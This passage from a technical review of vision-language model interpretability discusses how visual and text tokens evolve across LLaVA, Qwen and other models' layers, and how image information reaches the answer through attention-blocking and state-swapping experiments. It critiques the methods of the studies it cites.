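When the researchers scaled the visual token vectors down to a hundredth of their length, the early layers changed them about as much as they change text tokens, and visual understanding got worse. They conclude that the projector learns to produce long vectors that pass through the early layers nearly intact and fit the middle layers better. The experiment supports the claim that the vectors' length keeps the early layers from changing them much. It is weaker evidence that early processing itself harms visual understanding, because the model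 had never been trained on such short visual vectors.

*HiViS* (2025), a paper on faster text generation, also reports that visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B have larger magnitudes than text tokens in early layers. By the last layers, the two are roughly balanced.

### Separate cones for images and text

The dead tokens lie farther from text than the alive ones do. Earlier research compared whole images with whole texts. In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) studied frozen language models of about 7 billion parameters, with a small network trained to supply them with images, video or audio. For each example, they averaged the visual tokens into one vector and the caption's tokens into another, then measured the cosine similarity between the two after every layer.

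Vectors from the same kind of input all pointed in roughly the same direction, forming a narrow cone. Images, text, video and audio each had their own cone, and the similarity between image and text vectors was low.

Hidden states that lie in a cone can still encode different content. Suppose a picture of a dog has the state (10, 1, 0), a picture of a cat has (10, −1, 0), and a caption has (1, 0, 10). The two pictures have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first number, while the dog and the caption have a similarity of 0.10. A linear probe can still separate the dog from the cat perfectly using the second number, which is too small to affect the cosine much.

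Shukor and Cord also measured similarity inside each layer, on what attention and the feed-forward network produce before the result joins the running sum. Here image and text were much closer:

| Model | In the running sum | Inside the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B with networks trained for single tasks | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Frozen-language-model version of LLaVA-1.5 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

The similarity was highest immediately after attention. Shukor and Cord argue that every layer moves the two cones slightly closer together, and that this design helps a frozen text model handle images. Normalisation contributes by bringing long visual vectors and shorter text vectors to comparable lengths before each sublayer. But part of the similarity after attention may arise simply because a caption that follows an image can attend to many of the same positions as the visual tokens, so both receive averages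 of some of the same values.

The evidence that visual and text tokens become more similar in deeper layers depends on how similarity is measured. When Shukor and Cord compared only the most similar pair of visual and text tokens in each example, similarity rose clearly, especially in the middle layers. In the models trained for single tasks, the average over all pairs did not rise this way. Some visual tokens become more like text while others do not, as one would expect if some carry little content.

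They also found that the model uses many of the same weights for images and text. For each dataset, they kept the most important weights, judged by the size of each weight and of the activations passing through it. Two sets of questions about images shared 69% of the weights kept for either, and a set of questions about images shared 65% with a set of plain captions. Random choices would overlap by 33% to 54% at the two pruning levels they used. But large weights tend to rank highly for any input, so the true baseline is probably higher.

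Later work suggests that the separation between image and text states is less permanent in some models. Shukor and Cord had already found higher similarity between the two in the original LLaVA-1.5, whose language model was trained on images, than in a version with the language model frozen. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) plotted image and text states on three principal components and found that the two cones merged by the final layers when visual tokens entered at the input, but not in designs that inject images at many layers. The plot could miss a gap in other directions, so the merging still needs to be checked in the full space.

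### Linearity, dimension and spread

*MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) compares how visual and text tokens change in LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, two models built on the same language model, Mistral-7B. LLaVA-NeXT has a simple projector, while OmniFusion prepares its visual tokens with a small transformer. Running 16 questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, produced 1,563 text states and 21,964 visual states at each of 32 layers.

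Their linearity score asks how well a single matrix *A* can turn the states *X* after one layer into the states *Y* after the next:

linearity = 1 − min |*X A* − *Y*|²

The minimum is taken over all possible matrices, after both sets of states are centred and scaled to the same total size. A score of 1 means a perfect fit. Both models scored close to 1 for both kinds of token, though the score for LLaVA-NeXT's visual tokens declined slightly across layers.

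For text, this result provides almost no evidence about what the layer does, because a matrix acting on vectors of 4,096 numbers can almost always map 1,563 of them exactly onto any other 1,563. There are enough visual states for a fairer test if all 16 images are fitted together. But every layer adds an update to its input, so leaving the vectors unchanged is already a good fit whenever the update is small.

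A variant of the score is meant to isolate the update by replacing *Y* with *Y* − *X*. As printed, it gives the same value as the original, because

*X A* − (*Y* − *X*) = *X*(*A* + *I*) − *Y*

and the best choice of *A* simply absorbs the identity matrix *I*. Unless the code rescales the difference first, the second score isn't independent evidence.

The other two measures are more informative. Mussabayev and Mussabayev estimated intrinsic dimension by dividing each state's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In *d* dimensions, the share of states for which this ratio exceeds *μ* is *μ*^(−*d*), so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. The dimension of text fell steeply in the first few layers and settled at around 20. OmniFusion's visual tokens had a higher dimension than LLaVA-NeXT's at every depth.

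Mussabayev and Mussabayev measure anisotropy as the share of the variance that lies along the direction in which the states vary most. For visual tokens, it rose and then fell across LLaVA-NeXT's layers but stayed low throughout OmniFusion. These results are compatible with the narrow cones because they subtract the average state before measuring, which removes the direction that all the states share. In the example above, this would remove the shared 10 and leave only the difference between dog and cat.

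The paper attributes the contrast to OmniFusion preparing its visual tokens more elaborately, which may leave less for the language model to do. That is plausible, but the models also differ in training data and number of visual tokens, and the comparison uses only 16 questions.

A larger comparison supports the general contrast between image and text. Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, studied LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured intrinsic dimension, how evenly the variance is spread, and the angle between one layer's update and the next. All three measures settled after a brief early adjustment for visual tokens but kept changing throughout the stack for text.

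### Process then Retrieve

This contrast may arise because visual tokens arrive already organised by meaning, while text tokens acquire meaning gradually. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea mainly on PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers and 1,024 visual tokens per image, and repeated the tests on PaliGemma2-10B and Qwen2-VL-2B. The tests used 100 to 200 images, often with the question "How many objects are in the image?"

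The analysis began with nearest neighbours at the input. For words such as "car" and "ocean", the nearest vocabulary entries were mostly variant spellings, followed by unrelated fragments. For a patch showing a blueberry or a dog's eye, the nearest patches showed visually related parts of the picture.

This comparison favours the image, because the researchers looked for each word's neighbours in the entire vocabulary but for each patch's neighbours in a single photograph, and they picked the patches by hand. The input vectors of words also carry meaning. In Qwen2-VL, the neighbours of "democracy" included "dictatorship" and "fascism", and in PaliGemma2, "vehicle" and "automobile" were near "car". Krojer and colleagues provide better evidence for the same idea with their finding that visual tokens at the input match middle-layer vectors of words in context.

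Shanbhag and colleagues next measured how far each layer moves the tokens' hidden states. In PaliGemma-3B, text tokens moved sharply at layer 7 while visual tokens barely moved. In Qwen2-VL, text tokens moved sharply at layer 1. But both kinds of token moved a lot in the last few layers of all three models, and in the final layer of PaliGemma2-10B, visual tokens moved more than text tokens. Visual tokens can therefore be called stable only in the early and middle layers.

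They replaced the states at layers 15 to 17 of PaliGemma-3B with those from layers 2 to 4, and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. KL divergence is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical.

| Model | Early visual states copied late | Early text states copied late |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.20 | 34.23 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.28 | 40.89 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.01 | 11.36 |

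The researchers take this as proof that visual tokens change little or not at all. However, the gap between the columns is exaggerated because copying the text states also overwrites the last position. The model then has to predict its answer from a state that has skipped most of the layers, which would ruin the prediction even if every other text token were stable.

The numbers for images may also be low because the text positions already contain the image information they need by layer 15. Replacing the visual tokens would then change little, however different the replacements are. *Attend, Transform, or Silence* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that visual tokens continue to change substantially in late layers while their influence on the answer declines, and that freezing them after layer 24 has little effect on performance.

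Copying the early visual states into the middle layers of PaliGemma-3B gave a divergence of 0.89, more than four times the divergence for late layers. Shanbhag and colleagues consider this a moderate effect that leaves the visual concept intact, but it suggests that early and middle states are not fully interchangeable in the middle layers, where the model may still be using them. Copying in states from a different image would show how much the model depends on the visual tokens at each depth, and therefore how to interpret a small divergence.

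Ghosh and colleagues ran a similar test on captions across many pairs of layers. Replacing visual tokens with versions from earlier layers left the captions' meaning almost unchanged, whereas replacing text tokens did more damage the further apart the layers were. The same objection applies to their replacements in late layers. By contrast, deleting all visual tokens at an early layer badly damaged captions, and it damaged chains of written reasoning more than short answers. So a model can need continued access to visual tokens even if it hardly needs to change them.

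In a final experiment, Shanbhag and colleagues replaced eight visual tokens per image with the most similar words from the caption, and those positions then received more attention. They argue that text attracts attention because it still needs processing. But even the most similar word can be a poor match for a patch. They also don't report replacing visual tokens with unrelated words, which might attract just as much attention. They acknowledge that they used few samples and fairly small models, and did not retrain any model to test their explanation.

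### Do early layers understand the picture?

Yu and Lee assign the first four layers of LLaVA-1.5 to visual grounding. But Fan and colleagues found that models whose visual tokens skip the early layers answered no worse, at least when the tokens entered at layers up to 5 or 6. This suggests that the first four layers aren't needed to recognise what a picture shows. LatentLens also finds meaningful words at the input. Together, these results are good evidence that the vision encoder and projector do most of the recognition in LLaVA-1.5.

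The early layers could still contribute to visual processing by moving the result of recognition to other positions, rather than by recognising the picture themselves. This is closer to what Yu and Lee measured, since they probed the last position and not the visual tokens.

Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) test this reply in *HiDrop*. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B the same question with different pictures and compared the question's hidden states. The states were nearly identical in the early layers and began to differ clearly in the middle layers. Wu and colleagues then trained a version in which visual tokens enter at layer 9 and most are dropped soon afterwards. This version matched the original model's performance with about 90% fewer visual tokens.

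*VisiPruner* also reports evidence against early transfer. Hiding one half of the 576 visual tokens in the early layers left the score unchanged at 72.6, and hiding the other half lowered it to 72.4. This evidence is weaker because patches exchange information in the encoder, so the visible half may contain enough information about the hidden half.

A probe can detect differences between nearly identical states. The dog and the cat in the earlier example have a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet their second number separates them perfectly. Both measurements could therefore be right if a little information about the breed reaches the last position in layers 1 to 4, as Yu and Lee believe, without visibly changing the overall similarity.

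The late-entry models show that such an early transfer isn't necessary. When visual tokens enter at layer 5, no information about the picture can reach the question or the last position before then, yet the model answers about as well as the ordinary model. The ordinary model might still depend on an early transfer that a retrained model learns to make later. Testing this would require blocking the early transfer in the ordinary model without retraining it.

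The evidence against early visual processing is also strongest for the LLaVA-1.5 design. Visual tokens change far more with depth in Qwen2-VL-7B than in LLaVA-1.5, and Kim and colleagues' 3B model relied heavily on attention at visual positions. In models like these, the language model's layers may do visual processing that LLaVA-1.5's encoder has already finished.

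## How information from the image reaches the answer

Even if the early layers barely change the visual tokens, they may still move information from those tokens to the question and the last position. Probes and lenses can't show whether this happens, because a hidden state can hold information in a direction that no later layer uses.

Interventions test whether the model uses the information. Researchers change something inside the model during a run and check whether the answer changes. For images, they have cut the attention links between groups of positions, replaced visual tokens with uninformative ones, and copied in hidden states from a run with a different picture.

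### Blocking attention between positions

Zhang and colleagues borrowed attention blocking from research on text models. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model normally and record the probability *p*₁ of its answer.
2. Choose source positions (such as the visual tokens), target positions (such as the last position) and a window of layers.
3. In every attention head in those layers, set the score to minus infinity wherever a target would read a source.
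4. Run the model again and record the new probability *p*₂ of the same answer.

The third step extends the causal mask. The model adds a number *M*(*t*, *s*) to the score with which position *t* reads position *s*:

*M*(*t*, *s*) = −∞ if *s* comes after *t*, or if *t* is a target and *s* is a source; otherwise 0

The blocked weights become zero, and the other weights grow until they sum to 1 again. If a head gives 50% of its attention to the image, 30% to the question and 20% to the system prompt, blocking the image leaves 60% for the question and 40% for the system prompt. The result is a relative change in probability:

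change = 100 × (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / *p*₁

A fall from 0.80 to 0.56 counts as −30%, although the model would still give the same answer.

To test each layer, Zhang and colleagues blocked a window of nine layers centred on it. The effect plotted at layer 10 therefore comes from blocking roughly layers 6 to 14, so the layer numbers are approximate. Narrower windows have little effect, because information can pass in the neighbouring layers instead. In their tests on questions about attributes, stopping the last position from reading the question lowered the answer's probability by at most about 2% with a one-layer window, and by more than 50% with a 15-layer window.

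Blocking a link also leaves indirect routes open. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) points out that tokens between the question and the answer can still attend to the question, and the answer position can then attend to those tokens. If blocking a link has little effect, the link may carry nothing important, or the information may have reached the answer through other tokens.

### From the picture to the question to the answer

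Zhang and colleagues studied four LLaVA models: LLaVA-1.5 in its 7B and 13B versions, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B and Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They chose six types of question from GQA that LLaVA-1.5-13B answers with more than 80% accuracy, and analysed only the questions each model got right.

| Type | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | 1,000 |
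| Choose a category | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | 1,000 |
| Choose a relation | Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? | 964 |
| Compare attributes | What is common to the bike and the dog? | 570 |
| Logic about objects | Are there either women or men that are running? | 991 |
| Locate an object | In which part of the image is the dog? | 1,000 |

The main results come from LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers:

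| Position that reads | Position it can no longer read | Depth of the effect | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Image | Layers 0–4 | About 60% on average |
| Question | Image | Around layer 10 | About 21% on average for four types, less for comparison and logic |
| Last position | Question | Middle layers | Up to about 30% for choosing an attribute, under 20% for the other types |
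| Last position | Image | None clear | Negligible, except for a slight fall when locating an object |

Image information thus seems to reach the question tokens in two steps and then pass from them to the last position. To find out what information moves in each step, Zhang and colleagues separated the patches that overlap an object named in the question from the rest. Blocking the other patches mainly reproduced the early drop, while blocking the object's patches mainly reproduced the drop around layer 10. They conclude that the question tokens first receive general information about the picture and then the details needed to answer the question.

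The later step is well supported because a few relevant patches matter more there than the rest of the image. The early step is harder to interpret because the other patches usually far outnumber the object's patches, so blocking them changes much more of each head's attention. The early drop might partly reflect this disturbance rather than a loss of information about the scene. The drop is also much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Fan and colleagues showed that this model can learn to do without visual tokens in its first four layers, so any general impression formed there is not essential.

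Finer tests show that how image information reaches the answer also depends on the question's wording. When a question about an attribute or category ends with two options, such as "wood or metal", the last position takes information mostly from those options. Blocking its attention to the correct option lowers the probability of the right answer, and blocking its attention to the wrong option raises it. Around layer 10, much more image information goes to the correct option than to the wrong one. Blocking the correct option has much less effect in questions such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", where the options come before the end of the question and can't attend to the words after them.

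Zhang and colleagues also replaced the image with detailed captions and gave them to Vicuna-13B, the text model inside LLaVA-1.5-13B. The last position read directly from the captions in the lower layers, which it hardly did with images. With both captions and images, it read from the question in the middle layers.

Applying the logit lens to the last position, where the model predicts the next word, shows when the answer forms. Around the middle layers, the probability of the lower-case answer (such as "wood") rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the type of question. It then fell back towards zero, while the probability of the capitalised answer ("Wood") began to rise after about layer 20.

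The model seems to determine the meaning of the answer before its written form, which agrees with Yu and Lee's evidence that late states depend on the output token. But Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B shows no lower-case stage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this model skips it because it outputs a line break before the answer, which may already make a capital letter likely. The lower-case stage may therefore depend on the answer format and the language model.

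Removing the visual tokens from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-v1.6-13B did not reduce accuracy on the six question types, and it cut running time by about 40%. For short answers of this kind, the necessary image information appears to have been extracted by about halfway through the model's layers.

### Removing the tokens that show an object

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) studied where LLaVA-1.5 holds information about an object and how that information reaches the last position. They reached a different conclusion about the route.

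The photographs contained few labelled objects, and the target object covered about 2% to 4% of the picture. A photograph was kept only if the model identified the object in the original but failed when noise covered it. This excludes objects the model can guess from their surroundings, such as a keyboard in front of a screen.

Neo and colleagues then replaced selected visual tokens with an average token computed from 50,000 other images. They asked the model to describe the picture, to say whether the object was present, or to answer an open question such as "What is on the bed?" The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong:

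| Tokens replaced (average number) | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and two rings of neighbours (60) | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Unusually long tokens (3.1) | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Highest-scoring by gradient (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The gradient control replaces the tokens that a standard attribution method estimates have the most effect on the model's "yes" when it is asked about the object. Yet replacing 40 of these tokens did less damage than replacing about 33 around the object, so information about an object is mainly at and near its own position in the grid. The tokens with unusually long vectors, which some researchers think summarise the whole picture, matter little here.

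Neo and colleagues report that accuracy falls by over 70% when the object's tokens and their neighbours are replaced, but by only 15% to 33% when the object's tokens alone are replaced. Some of the object's information has presumably spread to nearby patches in the vision encoder.

The sample also seems small. Neo and colleagues describe a dataset of 4,318 images, but LLaVA-1.5's percentages for the object and gradient tests on descriptions and yes-or-no questions all match fractions with a denominator of 39. If the tests used only 39 images, the exact percentages are uncertain. The large gap between object tokens and random tokens is still convincing, and a second model, LLaVA-Phi, shows the same pattern with larger drops.

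Next, they blocked attention while the model answered 100 open-ended questions, with each reply starting "It is a". A score of 1.00 means blocking had no effect, and 0.00 means every answer became wrong.

| What the last position can no longer read | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and adjacent tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
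| All other visual tokens | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The last position appears to get information about the object directly from the object's visual tokens, mostly in the middle and later layers. In the early layers, it also seems to take information from the rest of the image, which Neo and colleagues interpret as context. No answers changed when they stopped the bottom row of patches from attending to the other visual tokens, although another study had suggested that models first collect a summary of the image in that row.

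### Two routes to the last position

Neo and colleagues found evidence that information travels directly from the image to the last position, while Zhang and colleagues found evidence that it travels through the question. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) explains much of this conflict by showing that models have both routes.

Their method is to swap hidden states between two runs. The question stays the same, but one picture shows a circle and the other a square. During the circle run, they replace the hidden states at chosen positions with those from the square run, and measure how far the answer moves towards "square":

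restoration = (*P*ₛ − *P*₀) / (*P*₁ − *P*₀)

Here *P*₀ is the probability of "square" in the ordinary circle run, *P*₁ its probability in the square run, and *P*ₛ its probability after the swap. If these are 0.02, 0.92 and 0.47, restoration is 0.5. Unlike blocking, a swap leaves every link in place, so it comes closer to testing what the model normally reads.

The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The third column shows how often the answer followed the question tokens when Salazar and colleagues swapped those tokens' states at every layer and left the visual tokens unchanged. The last two columns show the percentage-point change in accuracy when they blocked a link at every layer.

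| Task | Pictures | Answer follows question tokens | Last position can't read image | Question can't read image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | Shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Name an object | Photographs | 3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relate two objects | Shapes | 98% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relate two objects | Photographs | 91% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Locate an object | Shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Locate an object | Photographs | 90% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

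When the model names an object, its answer depends on the visual tokens. When it describes how two objects are related, its answer depends on the question tokens, which have picked up the image information by the middle layers. When it gives an object's location, the tokens its answer depends on vary with the image. In a photograph with many objects, the model may first have to find the one named in the question.

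Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted object naming towards the route through the question, but rewording the request did not change the main route in any task tested. This fits the earlier disagreement, since Neo and colleagues asked open questions about objects, while three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types offered two options and others asked about locations or comparisons. Salazar and colleagues found both routes in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3.5-4B too.

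The table also shows why blocking can mislead. Blocking tests whether the model needs a link, but the model may normally use links it doesn't need. In object naming, the model normally reads the visual tokens directly, yet blocking that link does no harm because the question tokens can substitute for it. Salazar and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the photograph with noise and copying in the question tokens' states from the original run. The model still named the object correctly in 82% of cases.

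The question's own words may not carry all the information on the indirect route. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that image information goes directly to the final token and to role tokens, the labels that mark whose turn it is, but not to the question tokens. Salazar and colleagues didn't swap or block the role tokens, but they suggest that information passing through them may explain why accuracy fell by no more than 1.6 points when the last position couldn't read the question.

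The route also depends on how much the model writes before answering. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects. When the model answered immediately, it needed the image only at the question tokens, and blocking the image from the assistant's label or the answer had no visible effect. When it reasoned in writing first, it needed direct access to the image while generating. On drawings of coloured shapes, blocking the image after 32 generated tokens did about two-thirds as much damage as blocking it from the start, and blocking it after 64 did little damage.

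By then the model had often written down the colours it needed. Putting those colours in the prompt also removed the loss, but adding text of similar length without them did not. Most results in this literature come from one-word answers, so they may not hold for longer answers.

### Losing and recovering the outlines of objects

These experiments all follow information out of the visual tokens. In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) studied what happens within those tokens. They used segmentation, the task of labelling every part of a picture with the kind of thing it shows. They trained three models with the LLaVA-1.5 procedure, each combining Vicuna-7B with a different vision encoder. They then trained linear probes at the encoder's output, the projector's output and the layers of the language model to assign each visual token one of 150 classes, such as "wall" or "sky".

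The probes were scored by mean intersection over union, which is computed for each class and then averaged over all classes. A class's score is the area shared by the prediction and the true label, divided by the total area the two cover together. If a probe labels 100 pixels as sky, the real sky covers 100 pixels, and the two overlap on 60, the score for sky is 60/140, or 43%.

| Encoder | Encoder output | Projector output | Best language-model layer |
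|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.4 | 33.2 | 40.7 |
| SigLIP | 38.7 | 31.4 | 35.4 |
| DINOv2 | 45.6 | 42.9 | 44.5 |

Scores drop at the projector in all three models, then rise sharply in the early layers of the language model and level off. Only the CLIP model ends with a higher score than its encoder. Scores also drop and then recover in LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL.

The language model receives the image only through the projector, so the information that becomes recoverable again in later layers must have passed through it. A linear probe on a single token can't recover this information from the projector's output, perhaps because it is spread over several tokens. The language model then converts it back into a form that such a probe can recover.

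To test whether patches correct one another through attention, Wu, Kim and Akata chose pictures in which the probes mislabelled some patches, for example labelling part of a ceiling as sky. When they blocked all visual tokens from attending to the patches labelled "sky", the mistakes disappeared faster from layer to layer. When they blocked attention to the correctly labelled ceiling patches instead, more mistakes remained, sometimes more than at the start. The same happened with two other commonly confused classes. Patches therefore appear to correct one another by sharing context, although a control that blocked attention to an equal number of arbitrary patches would make this more certain.

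The causal mask limits such corrections at the top-left corner, where patches have few or no earlier patches to attend to. Letting visual tokens attend in both directions raised the probe's accuracy on the first patch from 62% to 76%, and the gain shrank over the following patches. In the SigLIP model, it also raised the best segmentation score from 35.4 to 41.3. But these improvements in the hidden states did not consistently improve the model's answers. Accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.6% on questions about text in images and fell from 58.2% to 53.3% on VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people.

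LLaVA-1.5's early layers do process the image, making the outlines of objects easier to read from the hidden states. But Fan and colleagues' late-entry models located objects well without processing the image in those layers. This suggests that later layers can do the same processing, or that the answers don't depend on it.

### Running some layers twice

If certain layers do most of the visual processing, running them again might improve perception. In *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried this without retraining any model.

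In Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, repeating blocks within layers 8 to 35 still gave fluent text, while repeating earlier layers could produce garbled characters. Passing the state from layer 35 through nine of the repeatable layers again barely changed its direction (cosine similarity 0.996), but passing it through blocks from layers 1 to 6 changed its direction drastically (0.277).

For each new token, their method takes the state after the second-to-last layer and sends it back through a block of layers, then through the final layer. It chooses the block where the current position attends most to visual tokens. The table compares that choice with other blocks of nine layers in Qwen3-VL-8B. POPE tests whether the model reports objects that aren't there, RealWorldQA uses everyday scenes, and MMVP uses pairs of pictures that CLIP barely distinguishes.

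| Repeated block | POPE | RealWorldQA | MMVP | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.90 | 69.02 | 79.00 | 2,369 |
| Most attention to the image | 89.26 | 69.93 | 82.33 | 2,409 |
| Random | 89.17 | 69.89 | 82.33 | 2,417 |
| First possible | 89.08 | 69.02 | 82.00 | 2,407 |
| Middle | 89.01 | 69.41 | 82.00 | 2,400 |
| Last possible | 88.26 | 69.80 | 82.00 | 2,373 |

Repeating layers helps a little, but repeating random blocks helps almost as much as repeating the chosen ones, and helps more on MME. Most of the gain seems to come from the extra computation, so the experiment is weak evidence that visual processing happens at any particular depth. The last layers may be less useful to repeat. In Qwen3-VL-2B, repeating the last possible block lowered accuracy on RealWorldQA from 63.9% to 57.0%, while repeating the first possible block raised it to 64.7%.

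The method also updates only the position that is about to produce a token. The visual tokens keep their states from the ordinary run, so the method tests the effect of rereading the image, not reprocessing it. During the repeated layers, 52% of the current position's attention went to visual tokens, but Yang and colleagues call this evidence correlational. A direct test would block attention to the image during the second pass. If the gains remained, they would have little to do with rereading the image.

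### Breed in the early layers, answers in the middle

Yu and Lee believe that breed information reaches the last position of LLaVA-1.5-7B in layers 1 to 4. Zhang and colleagues found that the last position depends on the question tokens in the middle layers and hardly at all on information taken directly from the image. These claims conflict only if the early breed information contributes to the answer.

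Information about the image could easily be present at the last position without contributing to the answer. Suppose an attention head in layer 1 spreads its weight evenly over a prompt with 576 visual tokens and 40 text tokens. About 94% of its weight then falls on the visual tokens, so most of what it adds to the last position is an average over the image. *The LLM Bottleneck* showed that averaged visual tokens can be enough to identify a bird's species, so this average might also reveal a dog's breed. The head would add it even if the question were "Does this image show an animal?", which can be answered without knowing the breed.

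Information can also take the indirect route in the first few layers. If question tokens attend to the image in layer 1, the last position can attend to those tokens in layer 2. A probe at layer 4 can't distinguish this from the last position attending to the image directly. Neo and colleagues' results are consistent with both routes, since blocking the last position's attention to most of the picture in layers 1 to 10 lowered performance by 12%, while blocking its attention to the object itself had no effect.

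Salazar and colleagues give the best reason to doubt that an early signal determines the answer. When Qwen3-VL-4B named an object, swapping the visual tokens deep in the network still changed its answer. If all the image information needed for the answer had reached the last position in the first few layers, later swaps would have had no effect. However, that experiment used a different model and different questions, and the early breed signal may be weak.

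One experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B could reconcile the results. Researchers would ask for the dog's breed, so that the answer depends on it, and train probes to detect the breed at the last position. In one run, they would block that position from attending to the image in layers 1 to 4. In another, they would also block the question and the assistant's label from attending to the image in those layers. Comparing the two runs would show whether the early trace of the breed arrives directly or through other text. They would then copy the last position's state at layer 4 from a beagle run into a poodle run. If the probe detected "beagle" while the model still answered "poodle", the breed would be readable in the early layers but the answer would come from information that arrives later.

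## What the last layers do and what visual information they leave out

The last layers have to produce a hidden state that the output matrix can turn into the right word. Suppose LLaVA-1.5 receives a picture of a dog and the question "Does this image show an animal?" The gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No" is

score(Yes) − score(No) = (*u*(Yes) − *u*(No)) · norm(*h*)

Here *u*(*w*) is the output matrix's row for word *w*, and *h* is the last position's final hidden state. If two words' logits differ by *g*, softmax makes the higher-scoring word e^*g* times as probable as the other. With a gap of 2 in its favor, "Yes" is about seven times as probable as "No".

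The choice between the two words depends on only one direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, the difference between their rows. The final state may also encode the dog's breed or the colour of the grass, but anything perpendicular to that direction can't reverse the choice. If a middle layer encodes the decision in some other direction, later layers have to convert it. Asking for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no changes the required direction, even though the decision is the same.

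*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) tracks an answer through the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In the illusion, people misjudge which of several numbered dots a line would hit if it continued. The correct dot is 1, but the model favours 5, as people do. The researchers supplied the start of the answer and applied the logit lens at each layer. After "The line would hit the", the probability of "1" rose steeply in layers 35 to 45 and peaked at about 0.4 to 0.5, but "5" became more probable in the later layers. After "The topmost dot is the", "1" remained the most probable and ended at 0.94.

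The late layers clearly change the leading answer here. It is less clear that the middle layers had computed where the line goes, because their answer, 1, is also the number of the topmost dot and may be a common default. Moving the correct answer to dot 3 would help tell these explanations apart.

### Feed-forward vectors that favour the next word

Feed-forward networks supply part of the late push towards particular words. In simplified form, a feed-forward network computes

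*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ *v*ᵢ, where *m*ᵢ = *φ*(*k*ᵢ · *x*)

Here *x* is the incoming state and *φ* is a nonlinear function. Each *k*ᵢ is a pattern that the state may match, and *m*ᵢ sets how much of the vector *v*ᵢ enters the sum. The *k* and *v* vectors are fixed weights, so only the amounts *m*ᵢ depend on the picture.

In *Prompt the Unseen*, Jung, Yu and Shim (2025) tested whether the *v* vectors point towards the next word. They connected CLIP to a frozen Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers with 8,192 *k*–*v* pairs each, and trained only the projector. The model had to name the object inside a box given by its coordinates, and each test prompt stopped just before the name. At every layer, they took the three *v* vectors added in the largest amounts, applied the output matrix to each, and compared the three highest-scoring words with the object's name.

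In the lower layers, the words matched the name about as rarely as they did for randomly chosen vectors. Matches became clearly more common after layer 15. One pair in layer 16 responded mainly to boxes labelled "beach", "shore" or "ocean", and its top words were "beach", "Beach" and "beaches". Objects missing from the projector's training data showed the same pattern. In a four-choice test, the model identified 74.2% of these objects, compared with 84.2% of familiar ones.

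Matches then dropped at the final layer. Jung and colleagues suggest that this layer cleans up the prediction, for instance by suppressing noise, and does little to estimate the next word. That is plausible, but they examined only three of the 8,192 vectors, ranked by amount alone. A long vector with a modest amount can contribute more than a short one with a large amount, and many small contributions can together raise one word's score substantially. Applying the output matrix to the layer's whole feed-forward output would be a better test.

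### Why middle layers can give better features

A state specialised for choosing the next word may be a poor general description of the input. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used the hidden states of text models as features for 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. In nearly every task, some middle layer beat the last one, and the average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%. Picking the best of many layers would give the middle layers a slight advantage by chance, but probably not one as large as 16%.

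Part of their explanation is that middle layers compress the input, discarding noise while keeping what matters. They measure compression by the entropy of a text's token states:

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the states' total squared length that lies along the *i*-th principal direction. *H* is 0 if all the states lie along one direction, and log 4, or about 1.39, if they spread evenly over four.

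Entropy dips in the middle layers of Pythia, a model trained to predict the next token, but stays high throughout BERT, which learns to fill in missing words from the context on both sides. AIM, an image model that predicts the next patch, also has a dip and gives its best features in the middle layers, while the features of four image models with other training goals improve towards the last layer. Skean and colleagues conclude that predicting the next item causes this compression.

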